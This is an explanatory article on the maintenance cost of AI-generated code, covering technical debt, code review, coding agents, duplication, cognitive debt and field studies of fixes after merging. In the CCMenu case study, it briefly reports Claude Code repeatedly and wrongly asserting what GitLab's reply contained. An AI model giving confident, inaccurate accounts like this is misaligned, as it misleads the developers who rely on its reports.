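# The maintenance cost of AI-generated software, and agentic code review and automated testing as remedies

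## What do software maintenance, code review and automated testing involve?

The maintenance cost of AI-generated software is the time and money spent understanding, repairing and extending a program after an AI system has written it. Long before AI wrote code, programmers relied mainly on code review and automated testing to catch problems. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it is added to the program. In automated testing, a computer runs the program and checks whether it behaves as expected. AI systems now do part of the reviewing and testing as well as the writing.

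### Maintenance

Software does not wear out, but it needs maintenance as its surroundings change and its users want new things from it. Engineers usually sort this work into four types. The table gives an example of each, using a small firm's imaginary invoicing program. The purpose of each type follows the final draft of the international maintenance standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2021). Each type's share of maintenance work is a textbook figure from *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2018), University at Albany notes by the software engineer Jeff Offutt.

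| Type | Purpose | Example | Textbook share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Repair a problem that has come to light | Invoices dated 29 February show the wrong due date | 21% |
| Adaptive | Keep the program usable when its environment changes | The bank replaces the system through which the program collects payments | 25% |
| Perfective | Improve the program for its users, or improve its speed or structure | Searching old invoices takes a minute, and the staff want it to take a second | 50% |
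| Preventive | Remove a hidden fault before it causes a failure | Invoice numbers have room for five digits, and the firm has reached number 98,000 | 4% |

Offutt advises caution about these shares because they come from studies of the early 1980s, although nobody has better ones. Sources also classify maintenance work differently. The standard has a fifth type, additive maintenance, for new features, which the textbooks count as perfective. It also counts rewriting code to make later changes easier as perfective, while Offutt's notes count it as preventive. Under any of these schemes, fixing bugs is the smaller part of maintenance. An older edition of SWEBOK, a guide to the software engineering body of knowledge, attributes more than 80% of maintenance effort to work other than corrections.

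Most of the cost of a long-lived program comes after its first release. *Software maintenance*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, puts maintenance at 60 to 80% of a system's lifetime cost, and the Albany notes give the same range for effort. Offutt also cites a textbook figure of 90% but says it may be too high. These figures are rough and old, but few engineers would dispute that maintenance's share is more than half.

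Maintenance is expensive partly because people use a successful program for much longer than it took to build, and partly because code gets harder to change as people modify it. Around 1980 the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated a set of "laws" of software evolution. According to two of them, a program in real use must keep changing or it becomes less and less useful, and its structure grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to prevent that. The same kind of change therefore tends to cost more in year five than in year one. The programmer must first understand the code, and by then the people who wrote it may have left or forgotten why they wrote it that way. Hurried changes also introduce new faults, which somebody has to repair later.

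None of this applies to a script that someone runs once and deletes. The standard explicitly excludes such "throw-away" software, and a lot of AI-generated code is of this kind.

### Technical debt

Avoidable maintenance cost is usually called technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing cash investments. He wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code to reflect what it has learned. Until then, every minute that programmers spend working around "not-quite-right code" is interest. Immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer, but too much of it makes a program "unmasterable", and the interest can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

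*Technical Debt*, by the software author Martin Fowler (2019), gives the example of a feature that would take four days in well-organised code but takes six because the code is confusing. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. Cleaning up the code would take five days, so a team building only one feature would spend nine days instead of six. If the team had three such features to build, cleaning up first would reduce the total from eighteen days to seventeen.

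Unlike interest on a bank loan, interest on technical debt comes due only when someone has to work on the code in question, so the extra work that messy code causes depends on how often people need to change it. Real teams also lack the exact numbers in Fowler's example. They can only estimate how long a feature would have taken in cleaner code, and such estimates are poor. Anyone trying to measure the maintenance cost of AI-written code has the same difficulty.

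*Managing Technical Debt*, an article for practising programmers, later extended the term from first-time code to many kinds of shortcut, some of them sensible. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) defines it as design or implementation choices that put short-term speed ahead of long-term quality. The problems it counts as debt in the code are code smells, errors in the program's behaviour and security weaknesses.

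A code smell is a pattern in code, such as an 800-line function, that works but makes later changes harder or riskier. Programs called static analysers can find many smells by inspecting code without running it, so smells are easy to count across thousands of projects. However, the count is a weak guide to maintenance cost because a smell in code that nobody edits counts as much as one in a file that ten people edit every day.

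A code clone is code that repeats what other code in the same codebase (all the source code of one piece of software) already does. Suppose the invoicing program calculates sales tax in two places. When the tax rules change, a programmer who knows about only one place will update only that one, and the firm will send invoices that don't match its accounts.

A regression occurs when a change to software breaks something that worked before. For example, adding a new currency might break invoice printing in the old one. Long-lived software needs tests for features that already work because later changes can break them.

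### How a change reaches users

Suppose the firm's customers ask for a 2% discount for paying within ten days. A programmer takes a working copy of the codebase, finds where the program computes totals, and edits a few files. The version control system, which keeps the history of every file, can show the diff, which is the lines the change adds and removes. When the programmer thinks the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version of the code, with the diff and a description.

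Opening the pull request usually starts continuous integration, in which a server builds the program with the change included and runs the project's automated tests. These tests come in three broad sizes.

- A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. It might give the discount function a 100-euro invoice that the customer paid on day five, and expect 98.
- An integration test checks that several pieces work together, for instance that the discounted amount also reaches the database and the accounts.
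- An end-to-end test operates the whole program as a customer would, opening the invoice in a browser, paying it and looking at the receipt.

Unit tests are fast and help locate the fault, but pieces that pass alone can still fail together. End-to-end tests catch more of those failures, but they are slower and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a slow network. Most projects keep all three and rerun the old tests on every change to catch regressions. IEEE calls a maintained set of tests a precondition for safe modification.

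Then a person reads the diff. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied how reviewers at a large software company were coping with AI-written code. In its account, the change's author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author answers and revises, perhaps several times, until the reviewers accept the change or someone closes the request. An accepted change is merged into the main version and reaches users in the next release. If the discount is wrong on invoices in Danish kroner and nobody notices until a customer complains, the firm has an escaped defect, one that got past both testing and review.

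This kind of review developed as a lighter alternative to formal code inspection, a meeting where participants with fixed roles went through the code together. Authors have to wait for reviewers, and large diffs are hard to read properly, so the standard advice is for reviewers to respond quickly and for authors to keep pull requests small.

Besides finding defects, code review is meant to improve the code, spread knowledge, keep team members aware of each other's work, and create shared ownership, according to Newman and colleagues. In the invoicing example, a reviewer might remember that the program already has a discount function for bulk orders, and ask the author to extend it instead of writing a second one. Tests would not have revealed the duplication, because both versions give the right answer. After the review, two people have put their names to the change, and at least two know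 how early-payment discounts work, which will matter when one of them leaves. Newman and colleagues point to guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and the Debian operating system project that require human review of every pull request, partly because a human should bear the responsibility.

Human and automated reviewers all miss some defects and raise some false alarms. Researchers measure these errors with precision, the share of reported defects that are real, and recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. If a change contains twelve defects and a reviewer makes ten reports, six of them correct, precision is 60% and recall is 50%. A reviewer who flagged every line would have perfect recall, but precision would be too low for the reports to be useful.

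### Coding agents and vibe coding

For most of the history of programming, the person who opened a pull request had typed its contents. Early AI assistants changed this only slightly, by suggesting the next few lines for the programmer to accept or reject. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. To add the discount that the customers requested, an agent can search the code for the right place, write the change, run the tests, correct its mistakes and open the pull request. The agents that appear most often in research are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin.

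Vibe coding is one way of using such tools. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a February 2025 post, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy described asking an AI for changes out loud, accepting all of them, and pasting error messages back in without comment until they went away. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote, adding that the code had grown beyond his usual comprehension. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", an exemption the maintenance standard also makes. A month later, Willison (2025) recommended vibe coding for prototypes but judged that it fails to produce maintainable code for production, where developers are accountable for their code.

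Vibe coding differs from other work with a coding agent in how much of the code a person reads. A programmer can review an agent's diff line by line, as carefully as a colleague's work, or merge it after a glance at the test results. Some companies have made the second approach a policy. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review. Ordinary practice on public projects may be closer to that than the guidelines suggest. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in 2025 data had no recorded human review. Someone probably did read some of those changes, since a maintainer can look through a diff and merge it without leaving a comment.

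Agent-written code has grown very quickly in 2026. More than 40% of September's pull requests on GitHub, the largest host of software projects, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March number. Together these figures imply that the total number of pull requests, human and agent, more than doubled in half a year. They do not include how many of the drafts were merged, or how much people rewrote them first.

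The share can be higher inside individual companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts the share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes.

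Code is now fast to write but still slow to read. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It found that agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to finished software. The bottleneck was review, which took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has an interest in that answer. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

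## How does AI-written code become costly to maintain?

AI-written code tends to become expensive to maintain in three ways. The agent repeats code already in the program, it writes more code than the job needs or organises it badly, or nobody on the team learns how the code works. Human programmers cause these problems too, but agents can cause them much faster, and reviewers are already struggling to keep up.

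### Duplication

Suppose the invoicing program needs the 2% early-payment discount in five places: the invoice, the reminder email, the customer's web page, the refund form and the monthly accounts. A programmer who knows the codebase would write one function and use it five times. An agent given the five tasks in separate sessions may write five slightly different versions of the calculation, and the tests will still pass.

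A year later the firm raises the discount to 3%, and a maintainer has to find all five copies. If they have a 0.9 probability of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that they update them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% of the time, some part of the program keeps using the old discount. In practice the probabilities aren't independent, because a search for "0.02" finds every copy that contains that number and misses every copy that multiplies by 0.98 instead. Copies that look different are therefore harder to maintain than exact ones.

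An agent has to find a function before it can reuse it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents reuse code in five open-source Python libraries. They gave agents 75 series of five tasks. A good solution to each task would use functions from the library and, from the second task on, functions the agent had written earlier. The agent started each task with no memory of the previous one, but its earlier code stayed in the codebase, and the instructions listed the functions in that code and encouraged the agent to reuse them. The models were from 2026 and included GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash.

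The agents read 83.6% of the library functions they needed on the first task, but only 35.4% on the fifth. They nearly always read their own earlier functions, yet the share they reused fell from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth. So the agents often read a suitable function and still wrote another one. The share of series containing a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed hardly changed.

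Agents may be duplicating code at a steady rate, even though the share of series with duplication rises to 50.8%, because a series counts as duplicated once it contains one copy. A constant 13.8% chance per task would bring the share to about 52%. Even a steady rate is a problem in a codebase that receives hundreds of tasks. Another AI model wrote the reference solutions, so a sensible programmer might also have skipped some of the functions that agents "missed".

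How much an agent reuses its own code depends heavily on what it is told about its earlier work. In a further test with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, the agent reused 30.0% of its own functions when the instructions left out its earlier work, and 67.8% when they listed the functions' names and purposes. When the agent was given the complete source code, it reused only 29.2%. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse, so Ma and colleagues cannot say how much of the gain came from the list itself. Both the list and the encouragement are easy to add to an agent's instructions.

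*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's contributions in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. The researchers expected agents to write new code that does the same job as existing code in different words, where a person would copy and paste. Ordinary clone detectors miss such duplicates, so the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, and compared every new function with all the existing ones. Each pull request's score is the similarity of its closest match. Agents averaged 0.2867, almost twice the 0.1532 for people. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of code that was duplicated, and they come from a single project and from agents of 2025. Lines added and standard complexity scores, which the researchers measured across many projects, differed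 little between agents and people.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier over reviewers' comments in a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers infer that reviewers overlook the redundancy in agents' code because the code looks plausible. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the comments concerned pull requests in general, and nobody checked how reviewers reacted to the redundant ones. The difference in tone could also arise because some reviewers see no point in getting angry at a bot.

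The largest dataset on duplication comes from GitClear and GitKraken, which sell tools to software teams and analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. The table shows their main results, as reported in LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

| Measure | What it counts | Change by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of five or more meaningful lines | +81% |
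| Moved code | Existing lines that someone moved elsewhere, often so that several parts of the program could share them | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates to, or removals of, code that nobody had touched for a year | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses signs of unexpected input | +47% |

All five point towards more new code and less care for old code. However, they compare years, and a lot besides AI changed between 2023 and 2026. Only about a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes) were AI-assisted. If the other three quarters had duplicated code at the old rate, the AI-assisted quarter would have to duplicate code at more than four times that rate to produce an 81% rise. Some AI use probably goes unrecorded, and people may have changed their habits.

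The trend also predates today's agents. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to less than 10%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that the growth in duplication has recently slowed. The companies have something to gain from alarming numbers. For example, GitClear offers in its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* to produce the same data for readers' own teams.

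### Excess code and weak structure

Anyone who changes a piece of code has to read it first, so unnecessary code adds work to every change. It is also hard to remove. If an agent adds a check for a situation that can never occur, the next maintainer will presume it was added for a reason and have to find out what that was before deleting it.

Error masking is a common example. According to Harding, agents write code that never reports an error because this is quicker than working out which inputs a function might really receive. Suppose the invoicing program fetches the day's exchange rate from a bank, and the bank's service is down. Without masking, the program would stop with an error message pointing to the failed request, but with masking it might use a rate of 1 and send the invoice without reporting the failure. When a customer complains three weeks later, the maintainer has to trace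 the cause from only the wrong amount on the invoice.

Bad organisation has a similar effect, since a maintainer who wants to change one rule has to read much of the program. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) looked for bad organisation in 20 programs that AI agents had built from scratch. The agents used the model Qwen-Coder 480B and worked in MetaGPT, a system that assigns them different roles in a software company. The programs were versions of five applications, from a Pac-Man game to the back end of an online bookshop. In trial runs the agents had often put everything into one script or one very large class (a unit that groups data with the functions that use it), so the researchers explicitly asked for modular code.

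The agents split the code into files but scattered related behaviour among them, which Zhu and colleagues call a "modular mirage". They also found "god classes", which do far too many jobs, and duplicated code for using an outside service. The number of architectural smells rose closely with the number of lines of code (rank correlation 0.94), which the researchers present as an "inverse law" between volume and quality.

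That reading is too strong, because the study counted smells per program, and a program with three times as much code has more room for smells even if the code is just as good. The study also had no human-written versions of the 20 programs for comparison. More detailed requirements made no measurable difference to quality, though with 20 programs only a large difference would have shown up.

On 90 programming-contest problems, Qwen-Coder 480B wrote 11 functions that were too long, while the human solutions contained one. The human solutions had four classes with variables that only part of the class uses, and the models' solutions had none. A 2025 study by Santa Molison and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found AI-written code easier to maintain than human code. Zhu's team objects that the tool behind that result groups trivial formatting problems with structural ones. For real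 projects, the best evidence on complexity may be a before-and-after study by He and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, which found a lasting increase in complexity across 807 projects that adopted Cursor.

### One feature up close

Smell counts give little idea of what a maintainer runs into. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes asking agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a software project's latest automatic builds succeeded. CCMenu could already read this from GitHub, a similar service, and users wanted the same for GitLab. Doernenburg tried it with the coding tool Windsurf and Claude Sonnet 3.5 one summer, and later with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5.

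CCMenu can fetch build results with or without an access token, a string that works like a password. The existing GitHub code declares the token as optional, so the Swift programming language forces programmers to handle the case where there isn't one. The agent declared the token as required in the new GitLab functions. Nothing went wrong until the next task, when new code passed an optional token to these functions and the program would not compile. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, as a vibe coder would. The agent changed the calling code to pass an empty string whenever there was no token.

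The workaround removed the error and the feature worked, but the program now had two ways of expressing "no token", and every other place that called these functions would need the same workaround. The right fix was to make the token optional by adding a single question mark to the function's declaration. Someone who accepts any change that removes the error has no way of learning that there was a better fix.

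The agent wrote other code that did what the feature required but had similar problems. It rebuilt web addresses in several places although CCMenu already had functions for this, and its versions often left out features such as the option to substitute another address during testing. It proposed a cache that the program did not need, and could not explain why. It also wrote complicated logic to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab.

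Doernenburg calls the exercise an anecdote. He found that Sonnet 4.5's code was better than Sonnet 3.5's and needed less rework. He now uses Claude Code regularly, but still would not call the code high quality. Newer models may do better, but the 2026 models that Ma and colleagues tested still rewrote functions they had just read.

### What scans of real projects find

Liu and colleagues ran static analysers over hundreds of thousands of AI-written commits to see which problems the commits introduced and how long those problems remained in the code.

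The researchers included a commit only if the project's history contained an explicit trace of AI authorship, such as a bot's account name, an AI tool's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. This gave them 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), all in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The tools were GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, and almost half of the commits came from Claude. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 commits by hand and confirmed 99. The project containing the other commit was no longer available.

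For each commit, the team analysed the code before and after the change and counted only new problems on the changed lines. The latest version of the study, from October 2026, reports 484,366 such problems. Of these, 89.3% are code smells, 6.0% are errors in the program's behaviour and 4.7% are security weaknesses. The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches errors indiscriminately. This is consistent with GitClear's figures on error masking.

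Only 9.1% of commits introduced any problem that the analysers could detect, and those commits averaged 17.5 problems each. The share of commits with detected problems ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people use these tools for different work, so this is not a ranking of their quality.

Smells made up nine-tenths of the problems that AI commits introduced in these projects, but the commits fixed slightly more smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). They added more behavioural errors and security weaknesses than they fixed, and for security the ratio was about one and a half to one.

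The researchers could trace 464,900 of the problems to the latest version of each project, where 22.7% were still present. Problems more than nine months old had survived about as often (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that maintainers fix most problems early or not at all, but the evidence is weak because the two groups come from different commits. The time to a fix varies a lot between cases. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, code that silently discarded errors lasted a few hours. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin used an undefined variable that made the program fail whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

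The researchers checked 99 of the reported problems and found that about 86% were real. They also count a problem as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, so the survival rate may slightly understate the share of problems that nobody fixed on purpose.

The more serious limitation is that the study has no human baseline. Many programmers use AI without leaving a trace, so Liu and colleagues could not assemble a reliable set of purely human commits. Without that baseline, their data cannot show that AI-written code carries more technical debt than human code, and earlier research they cite found that code smells also linger for a long time in human code.

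In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare agents' fixes directly with developers' fixes. They will take issues that developers resolved before 2021, restore each codebase to its state before the fix, have agents resolve the same issue, and run the same analysers on both versions. They have no results yet. Because the projects are public, the models may have seen some of the human fixes in training.

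The analysers that Liu and colleagues used do not assess a program's overall design, its documentation or whether its tests are adequate, so even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss a lot. The analysers would probably not have flagged CCMenu's empty string or its needless cache, and they cannot detect whether anyone on the team understands the code.

### Code that nobody understands

A programmer who writes an early-payment discount function has to decide what happens when a customer pays only half an invoice before the discount deadline, and will probably remember the decision. An AI agent makes the same decision in seconds, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was one to make. If a customer disputes an invoice the following year, the maintainer can see how the code treats part payments but not whether the firm wanted it that way. The agent's original session has ended, and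 an agent in a new session can only guess at the reason.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term cognitive debt for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. She notes that no single person ever needed to understand a whole system, as long as the team together understood enough to change it safely. AI lets the gaps in developers' knowledge grow faster and makes them harder to notice, because a developer can accept working code without learning how it works.

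*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by working engineers. The writers describe code that passes its tests but that nobody can explain, and engineers who avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. One contrasts "a ten-minute fix" by someone who understands the system with "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does. Some think teams blame messy code for delays caused by not understanding it. These are experiences and opinions, and the reviewers deliberately give no figures for how common any of them is. The number of sources also peaked the month after a post by Storey popularised the term "cognitive debt", so the accounts are not entirely independent.

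Two experiments have measured the loss directly. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one small piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat tool. All the solutions had to pass tests. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

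| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI help | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The participants understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Those who relied heavily on generated code and copied the task description into the chat did worse. Using the AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the search for errors. On these figures the AI was well worth using, even though people missed more errors. But each task involved a single function, which the participants had written earlier in the same session. Nobody knows how the time saved in writing would compare with the extra time and missed errors in debugging thousands of lines six months later.

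The participants in that study still had to move code from the chat into their program, a step that coding agents remove. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

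The agent group finished faster and produced more accurate programs than the chatbot group, but did much worse on questions about what was in their code and how it worked. All the students then had to extend their programs using only the chatbot. The agent group started this task with better programs but did not end up far ahead. The chatbot group did better once the results were adjusted for the quality of the first version. Within the agent group, students who pasted in the task text or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Most students preferred the agent.

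The best argument against worrying about cognitive debt is that, in real work, people would usually still have the agent when they extend the code. If an agent can read the code and make the next change, it may not matter that no person could. Oertel and colleagues define cognitive debt as having too little understanding to do a particular task, and a person needs less understanding to describe a change and check the result than to write it.

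The argument fails when the agent gets stuck. Near the end of the CCMenu work, both agents had serious trouble displaying a user's picture. Claude Code repeatedly and wrongly stated that GitLab's reply contained the picture's address. Doernenburg gave up and wrote that part himself, which he could do because he knew the program. He also thinks that agents, like people, find complicated code harder to work with, so they are more likely to get stuck in the programs that people understand least.

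Vibe coding is the extreme case because the vibe coder never understood the code. The debt causes little trouble while that person keeps asking for changes and the agent keeps delivering them. According to research cited in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), the debt in AI-generated code often stays invisible until someone else has to extend the system. The engineers whose writings Tavantzis and colleagues collected suggest keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, writing down the reasons for decisions, and refusing to merge code that nobody can explain. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* notes that no study outside the classroom has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt.

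## Does AI-written code need more repair after it is merged?

Taken together, the field studies do not show that AI-written code changes more often than human code after it is merged. Whether it needs more repair is less certain. In two studies of public projects, AI-written code received bug fixes at about one and a half times the rate of human code, but one of these studies probably missed many of the fixes that people made. Several other studies find no difference, or fewer fixes. Where studies find more fixes, the difference is one to two per hundred pull requests or lines of code.

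### The AIDev dataset

Most of these studies use AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and the end of July 2025. The results therefore describe agents that are now well over a year old. Codex opened 87% of the pull requests. Claude Code opened only 5,137, although it produced almost half of the AI commits that Liu and colleagues scanned in 2026.

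AIDev pull requests are attributed to agents based on signs such as a bot account or a branch name beginning with "codex/", but these don't prove who wrote the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents by hand. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them and shared the work with a person in another 22%. A person had done all the work in 6%, and the rest were unclear. The pull requests attributed to people may also contain undeclared AI code. Both errors tend to make agents and people look more alike than they are.

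### Fixes within a month

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues asked how often a merged pull request needs a later one to fix it. They studied 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars.

Suppose an agent adds an early-payment discount to an invoicing program on Monday, and on Thursday someone merges a fix that edits the same file. The fix may repair the discount or something else in the file. The researchers first collected every pull request that AIDev labels as a fix, that was merged within 30 days of an earlier pull request, and that edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every change touches. They then checked whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. Two of the researchers judged 50 pairs and agreed on 45, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 judged the other 4,716.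 When one of the researchers rechecked a sample of the model's judgments, he or she confirmed 54 of the 60 fixes that the model had accepted.

Of the agent pull requests with a full month of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

The researchers compared agents with people only over the period for which they had data on both, which ended on 28 June 2025. In that period, 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%), a difference of about 13 per thousand.

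Some projects need more fixes than others whoever writes the code, so the researchers also compared agents with people inside each of the 218 projects that had both. This gave an odds ratio of 1.62. Because fixes are rare (95 of people's pull requests needed one and 3,968 did not), this means an agent's pull request was about 1.6 times as likely to need a fix as a person's in the same project. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so agents could have anywhere from 10% higher odds to more than double the odds.

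The comparison also mostly covers Codex and Devin, whose code received nearly all the fixes. By the June cut-off, only four Cursor pull requests had a month of follow-up, and Copilot's code had no verified fixes.

Maintainers can use the number of commits in an agent's pull request to help decide which changes to watch. Within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

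### Who makes the fixes

The same agent that wrote the code opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent-written code. People opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Devin. A person may still have found the fault and asked for the fix.

Agents probably don't do this much of the repair work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes only among the agent and human pull requests in AIDev, which contains just 6,618 human ones, about eight per project. Popular projects receive far more. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) counted 220,612 closed pull requests in 489 Python projects, and the five agents had opened only 9,428 of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore probably missed most of the fixes people made.

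A search that misses people's fixes also affects the odds ratio. It undercounts repairs to human code the most, because people make nearly all of those repairs, while agents make some of the repairs to their own code. This could account for some or all of the difference behind the 1.62.

Studies that searched projects' full histories found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes to people 87.7% of the commits that later changed such code. Even within the first month, agents opened only 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests to Devin's code and 13.3% of those to the other agents' code. When an agent did follow up, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. The researchers think their result differs from the 69.6% because they counted all later work, not just verified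 fixes. That may be part of the reason, but the missing human pull requests seem at least as important.

### Changes of any kind

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. The study excluded Codex because its commits do not identify it. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human ones. The gap then narrowed, and by the end of January 2026 the agents' files had received 9% fewer changes in total. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files.

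A file can contain code from many authors, so other researchers follow individual lines. They use survival analysis, which measures how long each line lasts before someone changes or deletes it and can include lines still untouched when the study ends. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, 28.0% of the agent-written lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of the human-written lines. Within the same project, agent-written lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human-written ones (95% interval 7% to 25% lower).

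That result weights every pull request equally. If every line is weighted equally instead, a few enormous pull requests dominate (one contains 42% of all the Devin lines in the data), and the difference is no longer clear. The lower rate comes from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code changed about as often as people's.

In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis to see how much such choices matter. In almost all of them, code from Copilot and the other closely supervised agents lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, the result depended on the choices made. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 versions showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code when the researchers counted each line as independent evidence. But lines in one project are not independent, since a single reformatting can change thousands of them at once. When the researchers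 allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

*Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, suggests the opposite. It uses a much larger dataset, covering ten agents and four programming languages, and tracks code for between three days and two months after the merge. Developers returned to code modified by agents more often than to code modified by people. The agents' code was also more likely to contain code smells, although standard measures of maintainability were broadly similar and followed similar trends.

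A second change to the same code may be the next step of the original job rather than a repair. Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which Devin changed its own code, and in 14 of them the change was part of the original work. A two-month study will include many changes of this kind.

### Changes that repair something

A line in the invoicing program may change because the discount was wrong or because the firm decided to offer a bigger one. If agents' code needed more repairs but received fewer improvements, it could be worse than human code without changing more often.

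The best evidence for this pattern also uses the most recent data. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed agent and human code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. The overall rate of change was 11% higher for agents' lines, but the 95% interval runs from 15% lower to 45% higher, so there may be no difference. Within 180 days of the merge, however, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. The rate of all corrective changes, which also include security fixes and reversals, was 49% higher for agents' lines (interval 5% to 112%).

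This does not reconcile the other studies. In the data from Sawada and colleagues, bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to agents' files (181 fixes) and 16.8% of the changes to human files (284 fixes), so the agents' files had fewer repairs as well as fewer changes. In *Will It Survive?*, corrections made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a negligible difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper as finding that changes to agents' code leaned towards corrections, unlike changes to human code, but the November 2026 version does not support this.

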